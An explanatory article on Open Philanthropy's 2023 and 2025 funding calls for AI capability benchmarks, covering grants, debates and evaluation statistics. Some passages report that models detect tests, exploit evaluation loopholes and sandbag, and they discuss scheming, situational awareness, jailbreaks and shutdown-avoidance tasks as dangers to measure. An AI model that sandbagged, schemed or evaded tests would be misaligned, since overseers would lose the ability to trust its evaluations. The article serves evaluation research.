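# Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals on improving AI capability evaluations

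## What the call was and why it was issued

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on improving capability evaluations was a public invitation to apply for grants, open from February to 1 April 2025. The funder wanted better ways of measuring what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, especially abilities that could help cause a catastrophe. It sought harder tests of dangerous abilities, research on how such tests work and what they predict, and ways for outsiders to test a company's AI model without endangering the model's security.

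Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In early 2025, its website split most of its work between global health and wellbeing, which also included farm animal welfare and scientific research, and global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which covered pandemics and advanced AI. The funder uses this term for risks of harm on an enormous scale, such as those threatening billions of lives. The 2025 call falls under its work on GCRs.

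A capability evaluation is the whole process of measuring what an AI system can do, including the tasks, test conditions, grading and reporting. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark is roughly like a school exam paper, and an evaluation is more like the whole exam, including its time limit, permitted tools and marking. Open Philanthropy added that a benchmark need not be fully public, which matters because a system that has seen the answers in training can recite them.

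Most of the systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge quantities of text, and the funder cared most about AI agents built from them. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. A chatbot can explain what a software vulnerability is, while the funder's example of an agent is a system that finds and exploits a serious, previously unknown vulnerability without human help. The call also uses the term "elicitation" without defining it. Elicitation means trying to get a model to show the most it can do. It matters because a model can score low either because it is weak or because the evaluator gave it a poor prompt and no tools.

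### Chronology and terms

The 2025 call had two predecessors, both requests for proposals (RFPs) that Open Philanthropy opened in November 2023 and introduced in its slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*. One asked for benchmarks of LLM agents on consequential real-world tasks. Open Philanthropy closed it on 26 July 2024, after making $25 million in grants. The other, *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, covered nearly any other evidence about those impacts, from opinion polls and forecasting surveys to controlled trials of whether LLMs make workers faster. It closed on 3 May 2024, after $2 million in grants.

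For about six months neither was open. On 5 February 2025, Open Philanthropy added a note to the page of the closed benchmark call saying that it had "recently launched" a new one. Applications were due on 1 April, and by 14 April a notice on the new call's page directed late applicants to Open Philanthropy's general call on AI governance and policy.

According to the launch post, Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, grants would range from $200,000 to $5 million, and anyone could apply, including individuals, universities, nonprofits and companies. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, and the funder advised those who already had a plan to spend no more than an hour on it. The call's page, which Coefficient Giving still hosts, gives the wait for a reply as two weeks near the top and three weeks further down, and warns that most applicants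 will get no feedback at this stage. Those who passed wrote a full proposal, which took two to six hours, and waited up to three more weeks. Applicants whose proposals succeeded then worked with a grant investigator to settle the budget, and could still change the project at that stage.

A week before the deadline, a member of the funder's staff advertised the call again in *Evals projects I'd like to see*. They wrote that many strong proposals for new benchmarks had come in, but that there was plenty of room left for proposals on outside access and the science of evaluation. They were most excited about access, but made clear that this was a personal view.

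Catherine Brewer wrote most of the text, in collaboration with Alex Lawsen. They thanked Asher Brass, Ben Garfinkel, Charlie Griffin, Marius Hobbhahn, Geoffrey Irving, Ole Jorgensen and Kamilė Lukošiūtė for comments on drafts, and noted in a footnote that giving feedback does not imply endorsing the result. They also thanked six colleagues at Open Philanthropy, including Ajeya Cotra, who had led the 2023 benchmark call, and Luca Righetti, whose essays on dangerous-capability tests supply part of the argument.

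### The argument for better measurement

Brewer and Lawsen start by noting that some experts expect LLM agents to outperform human professionals at almost every task before long, while others expect a modest effect confined to certain fields. Open Philanthropy could cite several forecasts from people who build the systems in support of the first view. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Shane Legg of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind estimated a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2028.

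The evidence offered for the other side is an odder choice. It is a 2023 survey of machine-learning experts whose median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could fully automate all tasks by 2048, but all occupations only by 2120. The two questions sound nearly the same, so the 72-year gap shows that expert forecasts vary greatly with wording, not that experts fall into two camps. This is arguably a better case for measurement than the one the drafters were making. Open Philanthropy's 2023 benchmark call gave a clearer example of a sceptic, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who holds that training on language alone will never bring a system close to human intelligence.

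Many disagreements about the dangers of AI stem from disagreements about what AI systems can do. The Open Philanthropy launch post gives the example of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. People who dismiss such scenarios often doubt that an AI system could become an effective autonomous agent with long-term plans. If so, a good test of planning and autonomy should shift their views, or at least show where the dispute lies.

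A footnote in the call quotes the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence on AI risk by an international group of experts, for the view that loss of control depends on whether AI systems will have the necessary abilities and whether they would use them in ways that lead to it. Capability evaluations address only the first question, so people who agree on every test score could still disagree about the second.

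Since the experts will not agree any time soon, Brewer and Lawsen turn to if-then commitments, which do not require them to. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take a stated action if its system crosses a stated capability threshold. For instance, it might promise to tighten its security, or to pause the training of more powerful models until safety measures are in place. The call cites the safety commitments that sixteen AI companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul as an example of the growing interest in this approach. The approach is attractive because people who disagree about timing can accept the same promise. A sceptic who thinks the threshold is decades away expects the promise to place almost no burden on developers, while someone who expects a system to cross it next year gets protection when that happens.

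All of this depends heavily on the measurement. Suppose a company promises to stop if its model can do most of the work of designing a biological weapon. If the evaluators do a poor job of eliciting the model's abilities, it scores low and nothing happens, even though it has crossed the threshold. If the test is too easy, the model scores high, but sceptics can reasonably reply that passing it proves little, which gives the company an excuse to carry on. The bargain works only if both sides accept the test as fair beforehand. Brewer and Lawsen conclude that governments, regulators and the public need robust measurements, and that evaluation is not yet mature enough to supply them.

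They name three problems:

1. Existing benchmarks for dangerous abilities are inadequate, and some have reached or are nearing saturation, the point at which systems score so high that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. The funder wanted tests that could rule in a danger, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence that the system can cause serious harm, as well as rule it out.
2. The science behind the tests is underdeveloped, since nobody knows how many abilities grow as models get bigger, how one ability relates to another, or how much a model will gain from post-training enhancements (whatever raises its performance after the main training, such as fine-tuning, better prompts or added tools). Today's results are therefore hard to interpret and a poor guide to tomorrow's.
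3. Third-party evaluators, who are independent of the company that built the model, already struggle to get enough access, and tighter security will make it harder. Keeping their scrutiny meaningful will take new technical infrastructure, new audit protocols and agreed rules on access.

Each problem corresponds to one of the three areas of funding, and the drafters expected most strong proposals to stick to a single area.

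Under the launch post, a commenter named Søren objected that the companies' safety frameworks are "safety-washing", that disagreement about AI risk is largely performative, and that no decision could be based on tests like Cybench (hacking challenges) or RE-Bench (AI research tasks), which the post had cited as good examples. The post's author replied for Open Philanthropy that companies were not the main audience for the results, that such decisions should not be made through voluntary frameworks in the long term, and that many sceptics were, in the author's experience, sincere. The author called the two benchmarks useful but imperfect proxies that would have to become harder and more robust before anyone relied on them.

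The first of these answers is a large concession, because company promises are the call's leading example of why measurement matters, and its own advocate sets them aside. The case then depends on governments and regulators using the results, which is plausible but differs from the claim about if-then commitments. The last answer is easier for the funder to accept, because the weakness of current tests was the reason for the call. Søren's remaining worry is that nobody will act on the better tests either, and grants for evaluation can't settle that.

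### The "evaluation gap" in 2025 and 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, weeks before the call, and appears in eight of the call's 44 footnotes, including at least one for each of the three problems. The drafters took the phrase "evaluation gap" from the report, where it meant that current safety evaluations were not thorough enough for the governance frameworks and company commitments that already relied on them. Methods were immature, and a model could pass its risk evaluations and still be unsafe.

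The quotation is accurate, but it supports a slightly different point from the one the drafters use it for. The 2025 edition's main example is OpenAI's o1 model. Users found ways around its safety training within days of release, and within three weeks researchers had publicised a reliable way to jailbreak it, that is, to get past its safeguards with carefully made prompts. This example shows safeguards failing after testing had ended, while the call is about whether tests can detect a dangerous ability at all.

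The same footnote then cites Righetti, whose view differs from the 2025 edition's. Righetti argues that current capability tests are good at showing that an AI system is safe but bad at showing that it is dangerous: if a system fails them, we can be confident it is safe, but if it passes, we still can't be sure it is dangerous. (Passing here is a bad sign, whereas passing a risk evaluation, as the 2025 edition uses the term, is a good one.) The 2025 edition warns that results suggesting safety may be wrong. The call's phrase about ruling in and "not just" ruling out fits Righetti's view, since it assumes that ruling out more or less works. The conflict is partly explained by scope, since the 2025 edition was discussing all kinds of risk evaluation and Righetti only capability tests, but some of it remains because a badly elicited capability test can also make a dangerous system look safe.

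A year later, reassuring test results looked less trustworthy. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) redefine the gap to mean that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. Benchmark scores often overstate a system's ability because it saw the questions in training or found a shortcut through a multiple-choice format. They can also miss risks. In one study, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable versions.

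Bengio and colleagues also report that reliable testing before release "has become harder to conduct". Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, and in some experiments they have underperformed when tested, a pattern called sandbagging. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed. Harder tasks alone will not fix this, since a model can hold back on a hard test as easily as on a simple one. The call lists sandbagging among its open questions for researchers but not among its three headline challenges, though given the 2026 evidence it probably should have been a headline challenge.

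The later edition largely supports what the call said about benchmarks. During 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their own testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. The companies had to make release decisions in the grey zone Righetti had described, where the old tests are no longer reassuring and no test yet exists that would convince a doubter. Bengio and colleagues add that results depend so heavily on the particular prompts and examples used that it is difficult to prove with confidence that a system cannot do something.

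The agreement between the two documents is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because Brass, Garfinkel, Hobbhahn and Righetti, all thanked in the call, were also among the many informal reviewers of the 2026 edition. But the 2026 findings on outside access rest on facts that don't depend on who read the drafts. Developers keep much of what they know about their models private, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, so outside researchers are often studying weaker models than the companies already have.

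## The 2023 call for agent benchmarks

*Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announced the call on 10 November 2023. Cotra had drafted most of it with her colleagues Max Nadeau and Isabel Juniewicz. The call aimed to fund tests that people who disagreed about what AI agents will be able to do would all accept as evidence. A benchmark could help settle that disagreement only if a high score would worry sceptics and a low score would reassure people who were already worried. Open Philanthropy thought almost no existing benchmark met both conditions.

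The drafters had some evidence that ordinary benchmark scores didn't settle disagreements about AI risk. In late 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought forecasters and subject experts together to debate the chance of near-term catastrophes. Sceptical and concerned experts made the same forecasts of how AI systems would do on MATH and MMLU, two sets of exam-style questions, but the debate produced little agreement about the danger. When both groups expect the same scores, results that match their forecasts give neither a reason to change its mind.

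So the funder wanted benchmarks from which researchers could extrapolate whether, and when, agents would be able to do any of the following:

- replace or outperform people in professions that make up a large share of the labour market;
- steal or destroy billions of dollars, kill thousands of people or spread weapons such as engineered pathogens, if that was their aim;
- hugely speed up research and development (R&D), above all in AI itself, by automating the steps that hold it back.

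Most benchmarks at the time tested chatbots on self-contained questions. A few tested agents, but either in text adventures and video games, whose link to the real world is debatable, or on errands such as finding a simple fact on a website. Even a perfect score on such errands would not show how close an agent was to doing a job.

Eligible projects had to produce a set of tasks in which an agent pursues an objective by acting on something outside itself, such as a virtual machine, the internet or other people, and report results from at least one baseline agent. One hypothetical task was to prepare a nice meal for four people, one of them vegetarian, within two hours and on a fixed budget. The agent would have to order the ingredients online and hire a human to cook them. Grants would range from $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years, including the cost of running the models.

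### The "three Cs"

The 2023 call puts construct validity first, meaning how far a test measures what it claims to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, and the call's example is well-being. An unhappy person who wants to look content may tell an interviewer that they are very satisfied with their life, so their score can differ from their actual well-being.

They wanted to measure how much impact LLM agents will have on the real world in the near future. This is very ambitious, since impact also depends on prices, laws and whether employers trust the agents, which a test of skill doesn't measure. In their webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, Nadeau and his colleagues used a more modest standard that a grantee can at least hope to meet, under which everyone should agree that a high score implies a real-world capability.

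Open Philanthropy was much more likely to fund tasks that come up in a real profession, or in a real crime such as identity theft, and that are set in a realistic environment. It held games to a higher standard because sceptics and enthusiasts would draw very different conclusions from the same chess rating, and the benchmarks were supposed to end such disagreements.

The second C stood for consequential tasks. The extreme example came from Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur who proposed asking an AI system to make a million dollars. An agent that could do this alone, for instance by starting an online business, would clearly be consequential. The drafters set a lower threshold, wanting the hardest tasks in a suite to take a typical human expert, in a fairly common and well-paid profession, a few hours or more. They were guided by tasks listed in Anthropic's safety policy, such as gathering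 resources by fraud and avoiding being shut down. Those tasks were meant to take a competent but not world-class expert roughly two to eight hours. Most tasks in a suite could be shorter, and the drafters warned in a footnote that some grants might go to benchmarks below the threshold if better ones didn't turn up.

The remaining C was a continuous scale of performance. Several LLM benchmarks had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50%, and a test that behaves like this is a poor alarm, because it reads "nowhere near" until shortly before it reads "mostly there". The drafters admitted that they didn't know how to prevent such jumps, but they had ideas:

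- Give partial credit. In one existing set of tasks, an agent built on GPT-4 tried to trick a volunteer into handing over login details. It researched the target and wrote a reasonable email, but the fake web page it built was unconvincing. Graders had only three marks available (complete, partial, incomplete) for attempts that could run to hundreds of actions. Experts could instead rate how close the agent came from 0 to 100, or count how often a human had to help.
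- Include easier tasks that mimic the steps of the hard ones, so that a suite might run from changing one feature of a small program to reorganising a large one.
- Pick tasks with a natural quantity to improve, such as the accuracy of a small model that the agent has to train.

Partial credit is in tension with construct validity, though. An agent that completes four-fifths of a phishing attack has stolen nothing, and how worrying its score is depends on how hard the last fifth is. A sceptic will say that the last fifth contains all the difficulty. The drafters suggest starting an agent partway through a task, which is probably the best answer because it tests the last fifth directly.

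### What the funder would give up, and what it ruled out

Open Philanthropy was willing to give up several things that benchmark builders usually value. A single task could take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run. Human judges could do the grading, and they would have to in one example from the slides, because whether LLMs have surpassed call-centre workers depends on what customers prefer. Two runs of the same agent on the same task could end differently because people and live websites don't always behave the same way. A suite could contain only ten or twenty tasks, compared with 812 in WebArena, a benchmark of web errands such as cancelling an order.

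Allowing a small suite of tasks makes scores much less precise. If an agent has an even chance on each task and the tasks are independent, the standard error of its score on 812 tasks is √(0.25/812), or about 1.8 percentage points. On 20 tasks it is √(0.25/20), or about 11 points, so a new model could score 60% where the old one scored 45% through luck. A tiny suite therefore can't show the steady improvement that the drafters also wanted unless each task yields many partial marks or evaluators run it many times. The drafters accepted a "fundamental tension" between the three Cs and these conveniences, but a small suite also creates a conflict among the three Cs, between showing steady improvement and meeting the other two.

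The call was narrow. It excluded projects mainly about designing better agents, and tests that feed a question to an LLM on its own and grade its reply. It also excluded tests of whether models refuse harmful requests when users try to trick them, because the funder wanted to know how competent an agent is when it doesn't refuse. Some researchers had argued that separating competence from resistance to such tricks is artificial, because a system that is easy to trick has little commercial use. The funder found this plausible but still excluded those tests. Tests of a model's values, ethics or fairness were also ineligible, as were projects to apply LLMs to good causes.

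### The sister call

The broader call that Cotra launched the same day covered controlled trials, surveys and forecasts. Its first example was a randomised trial, in which researchers give an AI tool to some workers and not to others. GitHub had found in 2022 that its Copilot assistant cut the time programmers needed for one small job from about two hours to one. In a 2023 Harvard Business School paper, consultants with GPT-4 did many tasks faster and better than colleagues without it, but did some tasks worse.

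Open Philanthropy also suggested properly sampled polls on how people use LLMs, interviews with companies deploying agents, collections of thousands of user anecdotes, and games in which people bet on what a model can do. It was especially interested in conditional forecasts, where experts estimate the real-world effects if AI systems reach a given score on a given benchmark. These forecasts would have complemented the benchmarks, because a score combined with an agreed forecast of its consequences comes much closer than a score alone to the ambitious construct Open Philanthropy wanted to measure, which includes how much impact agents will have.

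The funder warned that it would reject more proposals here because their usefulness would vary more. One grant gave the research group Rethink Priorities $115,887 for surveys and interviews on how people use LLMs, according to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Research on LLM Use*, a copy of the funder's data. Another was for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. This is probably the $1,071,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute listed on the site of Good Ventures, a foundation that funds Open Philanthropy's grants. If so, the panel received about half of the call's $2 million.

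### What $25 million bought

Open Philanthropy spent more than ten times as much on the benchmark call. The largest known grant went to FutureHouse, a nonprofit that wants to build AI systems able to do science. It received $2,946,250 over two years for benchmarks of biology research. Open Philanthropy reported giving Stanford University $2,937,000 for a benchmark of cybersecurity skills, in a project led by the computer scientist Percy Liang. New York University received $2,077,350 for a benchmark of cyber operations, according to Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. Open Philanthropy also gave $1,721,079 to the University of Maryland for another cybersecurity benchmark, and $1.7 million to the Center for Open Science, which works on making research more reliable, to test how well LLMs can evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific studies.

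Eleven smaller grants ranged from $100,000 to just over $1 million. The sixteen grants add up to about $19.2 million, roughly three-quarters of the total.

| Subject | Grants | Total | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking and cyber operations | 4 | $7.5 million | Stanford (Liang), New York University, Maryland, Illinois |
| Biology and general science | 2 | $4.6 million | FutureHouse, Center for Open Science |
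| AI and machine-learning research | 4 | $3.6 million | Algorithmic Research Group, Stanford (Hashimoto), Princeton (Narayanan), Boston |
| Software, data science and office work | 4 | $2.9 million | Princeton (Narasimhan), Berkeley, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon |
| Forecasting | 2 | $0.6 million | Metaculus, Forecasting Research Institute |

Jobs came first in the list of impacts that the benchmarks were supposed to predict, but the grants closest to ordinary professional work received about 15% of this money, while those for hacking received nearly 40%. The untraced quarter could change these shares somewhat, but the funder was already spending heavily on dangerous abilities under a call that was not limited to them.

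The University of Illinois received $800,000 for hacking benchmarks in January 2024. Daniel Kang, who works there, got a further $265,000 in April 2025, about nine months after the 2023 call closed. Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* attributes the second award to that call.

In a 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra said she was "pretty happy" with the result. She called it by far the narrowest and most deeply justified technical call that Open Philanthropy had put out by then. Her main message to applicants had been that their tasks were probably too easy, even if they thought otherwise. She also gave the case against her approach, saying she could have funded twice as much work across ten areas with much less effort.

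### Cybench and LAB-Bench

On the 2025 call's page, the funder, Coefficient Giving, names two benchmarks from the 2023 call, Cybench and LAB-Bench. Governments were already using both when the 2025 call opened. The AI safety institutes of the United Kingdom and the United States, government bodies that test advanced models, ran them on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Testers used other tasks from the 2023 grants in private.

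Cybench, from Liang's group at Stanford, consists of capture-the-flag tasks. Capture-the-flag is a standard kind of hacking contest in which the organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable program or server, and a player proves the break-in by producing the string. Grading is easy because the flag is either right or wrong. The tasks need several steps, and according to Coefficient Giving the hardest take humans days, well beyond the few hours that the 2023 drafters had asked for.

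Cybench's weak point is construct validity. Capture-the-flag puzzles are designed to be solvable, while a real attacker has no guarantee that a way in exists or can be found. Coefficient Giving similarly criticizes Cybench for measuring a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability without directly testing whether a system can discover the most valuable unknown vulnerabilities.

FutureHouse released *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) in July 2024 as a set of 2,457 questions in eight broad categories. Rodriques argued that most science tests measure knowledge, whereas these questions measure whether a model can do the tasks that research requires, such as extracting information, designing laboratory protocols, and reasoning about tables and figures. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, a version for the British institute's open-source testing software, lets an evaluator test a model on one category of questions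 with a single command.

LAB-Bench is very different from a set of ten or twenty messy tasks with human judges. It comes close to putting questions to a bare LLM, which the 2023 call had ruled out. It could still qualify because the drafters accepted tasks that a bare LLM could in theory do, provided that the project evaluated an agent on them, and Rodriques presented LAB-Bench as a test for both language models and agents. But answering a question with a known answer is only a proxy for doing research, and by early 2025 one model had already matched or beaten humans in two of the five categories tested.

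Both of the benchmarks that the institutes adopted have objective answers, and LAB-Bench has many questions. Two cases are weak evidence, but I suspect that convenience mattered more than the drafters allowed. An institute testing a model shortly before its release has little time to recruit judges or repeat an expensive task until the noise averages out. Objective answers and large numbers of questions, which the drafters of the 2023 call were willing to sacrifice, may therefore be what gets a benchmark used.

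### The objection that benchmarks speed up AI

A good benchmark also shows developers what to work on. It can reveal commercial uses and attract investment, and it lets researchers quickly see which changes help. These effects concerned Open Philanthropy because it thought the world was unprepared for very powerful AI and that hastening its arrival was therefore harmful, other things being equal.

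In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, Cotra (2023) conceded much of the objection, telling the people she consulted that she expected the work to shorten the time until superhuman AI. She thought two benefits outweighed this. If such AI was close, better measurement would convince people of it, and it would make if-then precautions possible.

She was also worried about the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic person tends to do it, even if most of the others would rightly have refused. To guard against this, Cotra wrote to 47 fairly senior people to ask whether running the call would be good or bad on balance. All of them had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI (the risk that it destroys humanity or its future). She tried to include academics, company staff, policy people and the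 pessimistic Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Thirty of the 47 people replied. Eleven answered "positive", fourteen "lean positive", four "no idea", one "lean negative" and none "negative". Their gut reactions were less settled, with sixteen in favour and eleven torn. The overall result is fairly robust to the missing replies, because the 25 favourable answers are a majority of all 47 people.

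It is more sensitive to who was asked. Cotra picked the people herself, and one who replied was her husband, Paul Christiano. His organisation housed ARC Evals, whose tests she had cited as the model for the project, though she barred ARC Evals from applying because of the marriage. Respondents were also told to ignore opportunity cost, so the survey couldn't show whether they thought this was a good use of the money. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the most favourable, thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra could be doing something better with her time.

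In his written answer, Nate Soares, who chose "no idea", thought there was a good chance that evaluations would miss the real problems and give a false sense of security. Even if they worked, he said, nobody had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous abilities arrived. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but only if the money didn't pay for advances in agents. He thought a $5 million run to train a large model in many game environments would be bad, but small fine-tuning runs under about $1 million were probably fine. Jonathan Uesato supported the call but was even more confident about tests of dangerous abilities, because they focus more on safety and do less to advance AI in general. The 2025 call moved toward such tests.

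A bolder reply would have been that speeding up agents might not be harmful at all. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) contains a version of this argument, in which fears of an AI takeover come mainly from training ever larger systems whose inner workings nobody understands, while an agent that breaks its work into steps humans can read is an unusually safe way to build a powerful system. Cotra's case didn't depend on this, since she had granted that acceleration was a downside.

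Open Philanthropy judged the risks to be real but smaller than the benefits, and went ahead. Its rule against funding better agents gave some protection, and it said in the webinar slides that grantees could sometimes reduce the risk by keeping a benchmark private. Privacy has limited value here, because a benchmark meant to persuade sceptics works better if they can inspect it.

The argument resumed in July 2024, when defun (2024) objected in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that two grants had gone to professors who build agents. Princeton had received $1,045,620 for Karthik Narasimhan's software engineering benchmark, and Narasimhan described his goal as building intelligent agents. Carnegie Mellon had received $547,452 for Graham Neubig's benchmark of web-based office work, and Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, which was developing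 an open-source agent that writes software.

One commenter replied that it can be good to pay someone for useful work even if they also do harmful work. A funder can easily check whether a benchmark got built, which eases the usual worry that the money will go to the harmful work. The commenter thought these benchmarks would mostly replace others that developers could have aimed at anyway, but was still mildly sceptical, suspecting that most such projects end up underwhelming. There was also disagreement about the sums. $1 million looked high next to the roughly $100,000 that the research group Epoch AI was advertising for a six-month contract to lead a mathematics benchmark, though it was ordinary for an academic grant.

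Checking the output doesn't fully answer defun. The call required results from a baseline agent, so every grantee had to build or adapt one, and the drafters accepted that this might incidentally improve agent design. At the webinar, Nadeau had said he expected most of the effort to go into measurement. That was reasonable, but researchers who build agents professionally have good reason to use what they learn.

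FutureHouse is arguably a harder case than either professor. It aims to automate scientific research, and Rodriques introduced LAB-Bench as a way to measure progress towards that goal. Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI would speed up R&D, and its largest known grant under the call went to FutureHouse, which was trying to bring that about.

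## Benchmarks hard enough to show that a danger is present

By early 2025, testers were using benchmarks that Open Philanthropy had funded, but these were much better at showing that a model lacked a dangerous ability than that it had one. A model that can't solve Cybench's hacking puzzles is probably not a dangerous hacker, but solving them mainly shows skill at puzzles. The first funding area in the 2025 call was for tests that could show that a danger is present.

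### Four dangerous abilities

Open Philanthropy listed four abilities that it particularly wanted to test. The first was AI R&D, meaning the automation of many or all of the tasks that top AI researchers and engineers do. The request drew on the priorities in Karnofsky (2024), *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, which explains why this ability could be dangerous. Karnofsky estimates that the top AI research teams have at most a few hundred people each. An AI model that could do their work might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more, who would then build better models. Other dangerous abilities could then appear faster than anyone could prepare for them, and a company or country with a lead of a few months could end up far ahead.

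The next target was "rapid adaptation to, and mastery of, novel adversarial environments". A chess engine is superhuman in one adversarial environment, but only because its makers built it for chess. The drafters wanted to know whether a system could work out winning strategies in several unfamiliar contests without special preparation, such as new games, cyber conflict or acquiring resources. An AI system outside human control would face a contest of this kind against people trying to stop it. The request includes games, although the 2023 drafters distrusted them, because the ability being measured is coping with a new contest.

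The drafters also wanted tests of abilities that would help an AI system undermine human oversight, such as scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate), situational awareness (knowing, for example, that it is being tested) and persuasion. The people in charge might not notice a problem, or the system might talk them out of acting on it. Low scores are least reassuring for these abilities, because a model that has them could recognise the test and deliberately do badly.

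For cyberoffense, Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks covering the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from scouting a target to breaking in and doing the damage. It also wanted testers to compare scores with what particular attackers can do, on a scale from amateurs to the best state agencies. A minister would find "can do what a criminal gang can do" much more useful than "solves 40% of the tasks". Karnofsky thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker here than for some of the other risks. He was looking for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or some real chance of more than $100 billion. The NotPetya attack of 2017, one of the worst on record, cost an estimated $10 billion.

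Biological and chemical weapons are missing from the list, although they account for two of Karnofsky's six tripwires. An applicant could still propose a benchmark for them, because the funder would consider other targets if a threat model showed that the ability being tested was necessary for a catastrophe. But the benchmarks had to test AI agents, and Karnofsky's basic case is a model that coaches a person with no special expertise through making a weapon. A test of that has to measure how well the person does with the model's help. Brewer and Lawsen made the same distinction when they recommended Lab-MM, a test of how well LLMs help novices with laboratory work, but noted that it doesn't test agents.

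### AI research as an early warning

Open Philanthropy had another reason to put AI R&D first. It expected AI systems to become good at AI research before they became good at biology, chemistry or weapons development, so rising scores on AI R&D tests would give warning of those other abilities. Machine learning experiments give results quickly, involve almost no physical work and have produced plenty of material for models to learn from. AI companies also have a strong commercial reason to train their models to do this research. Karnofsky makes much the same argument, and concludes that it may make sense to prioritise these tests even if the feedback loop isn't a risk.

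If AI research is the easiest kind of research for an AI system, then a system that is bad at it is probably bad at the other kinds too. A high score on AI research tasks is much weaker evidence of skill at the other kinds. Machine learning needs no hands and gives quick feedback, so a model could be excellent at training small neural networks and useless in a wet lab. The proxy can therefore help to rule out dangerous skill in biology, but it can't show that such skill is present, which is what the drafters wanted the new tests to do.

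The proxy also misses specialised tools, such as AI models that help design biological molecules, which could become dangerous without being able to do any AI research. The warning might also be short, since a model able to automate AI research might, as Karnofsky notes, adapt quickly to research in other important fields. The feedback loop alone would still justify measuring AI R&D.

### Ruling out and ruling in

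Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI models are dangerous and the rest are harmless, so a tester who knows nothing else gives each model a 10% chance of being dangerous. The tester can use an easy test, which nearly all dangerous models and half of the harmless ones pass, or a hard test, which half of the dangerous models and almost no harmless ones pass.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 99 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
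| Harmless models that pass | 450 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 99/549 = 18% | 50/59 = 85% |
| Chance of danger after a fail | 1/451 = 0.2% | 50/941 = 5% |

Failing the easy test is very good evidence that a model isn't dangerous, but a pass only raises the chance of danger from 10% to 18%, which is a weak reason to halt a release. A pass on the hard test is good evidence of danger, but a fail only cuts the chance of danger by about half, because half of the dangerous models fail too. So hard tests can't replace easy ones.

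Even running both tests can leave a tester no better informed. Suppose the two results are independent given whether the model is dangerous. A model that passes both tests then has a 92% chance of being dangerous. A model that passes the easy test and fails the hard one has a 10% chance, the same as the tester's estimate before running either.

The 85% depends heavily on how rarely harmless models pass the hard test. If 10% of them passed instead of 1%, perhaps because the answers had leaked into their training data, a model that passed would have only a 36% chance of being dangerous. The 0.2% also depends on how well the testers elicit the models' abilities. If poor elicitation made half of the dangerous models and three-quarters of the harmless ones fail the easy test, a model that failed would still have a 7% chance of being dangerous.

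*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind many safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The first is that a model that doesn't show an ability in evaluations probably can't use it to cause harm, and the second is that evaluators will see precursors before dangerous abilities arrive. Poor elicitation undermines the first, and sudden jumps in ability undermine the second.

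In an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Righetti explains how real tests of biological skill have ended up like the easy test. The UK AI Safety Institute had experts write questions that a web search can't answer, and leading models matched biology PhD students who had an hour per question and full internet access. A skeptic could say that knowing facts is different from getting an experiment to work. FutureHouse then tested whether models could troubleshoot laboratory protocols and got a reassuring result, with models doing much worse than PhD-level researchers.

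But Righetti says that if a later model passed, a novice still might not know which questions to ask it, or might lack the manual skill to follow its advice. Even if a trial showed that novices did better in a laboratory with AI help, doubters could say that the virus was an easy one, that terrorists don't have proper laboratories, or that the real obstacles lie elsewhere.

Righetti proposes starting from a test that would convince people and working backwards. In his hypothetical "gold standard", a large group of non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each person would get $50,000 and a secure laboratory set up like a garage, perhaps with three months to finish and a prize for succeeding. He admits that the result would still need interpreting, since people might disagree about whether a 5% success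 rate was alarming enough or whether it had to be 50%.

Readers raised the possibility that both groups would do well. One concluded that this would be bad news, but that safeguards on AI models would probably do little to help. A benchmark that only an AI agent takes can't detect this problem, because it has no control group of people working without the AI. Trials like Righetti's were outside the benchmark area for the same reason Lab-MM was. Coefficient Giving still lists trials with human novices on the call's page, but under the science of evaluation and only as something to plan towards.

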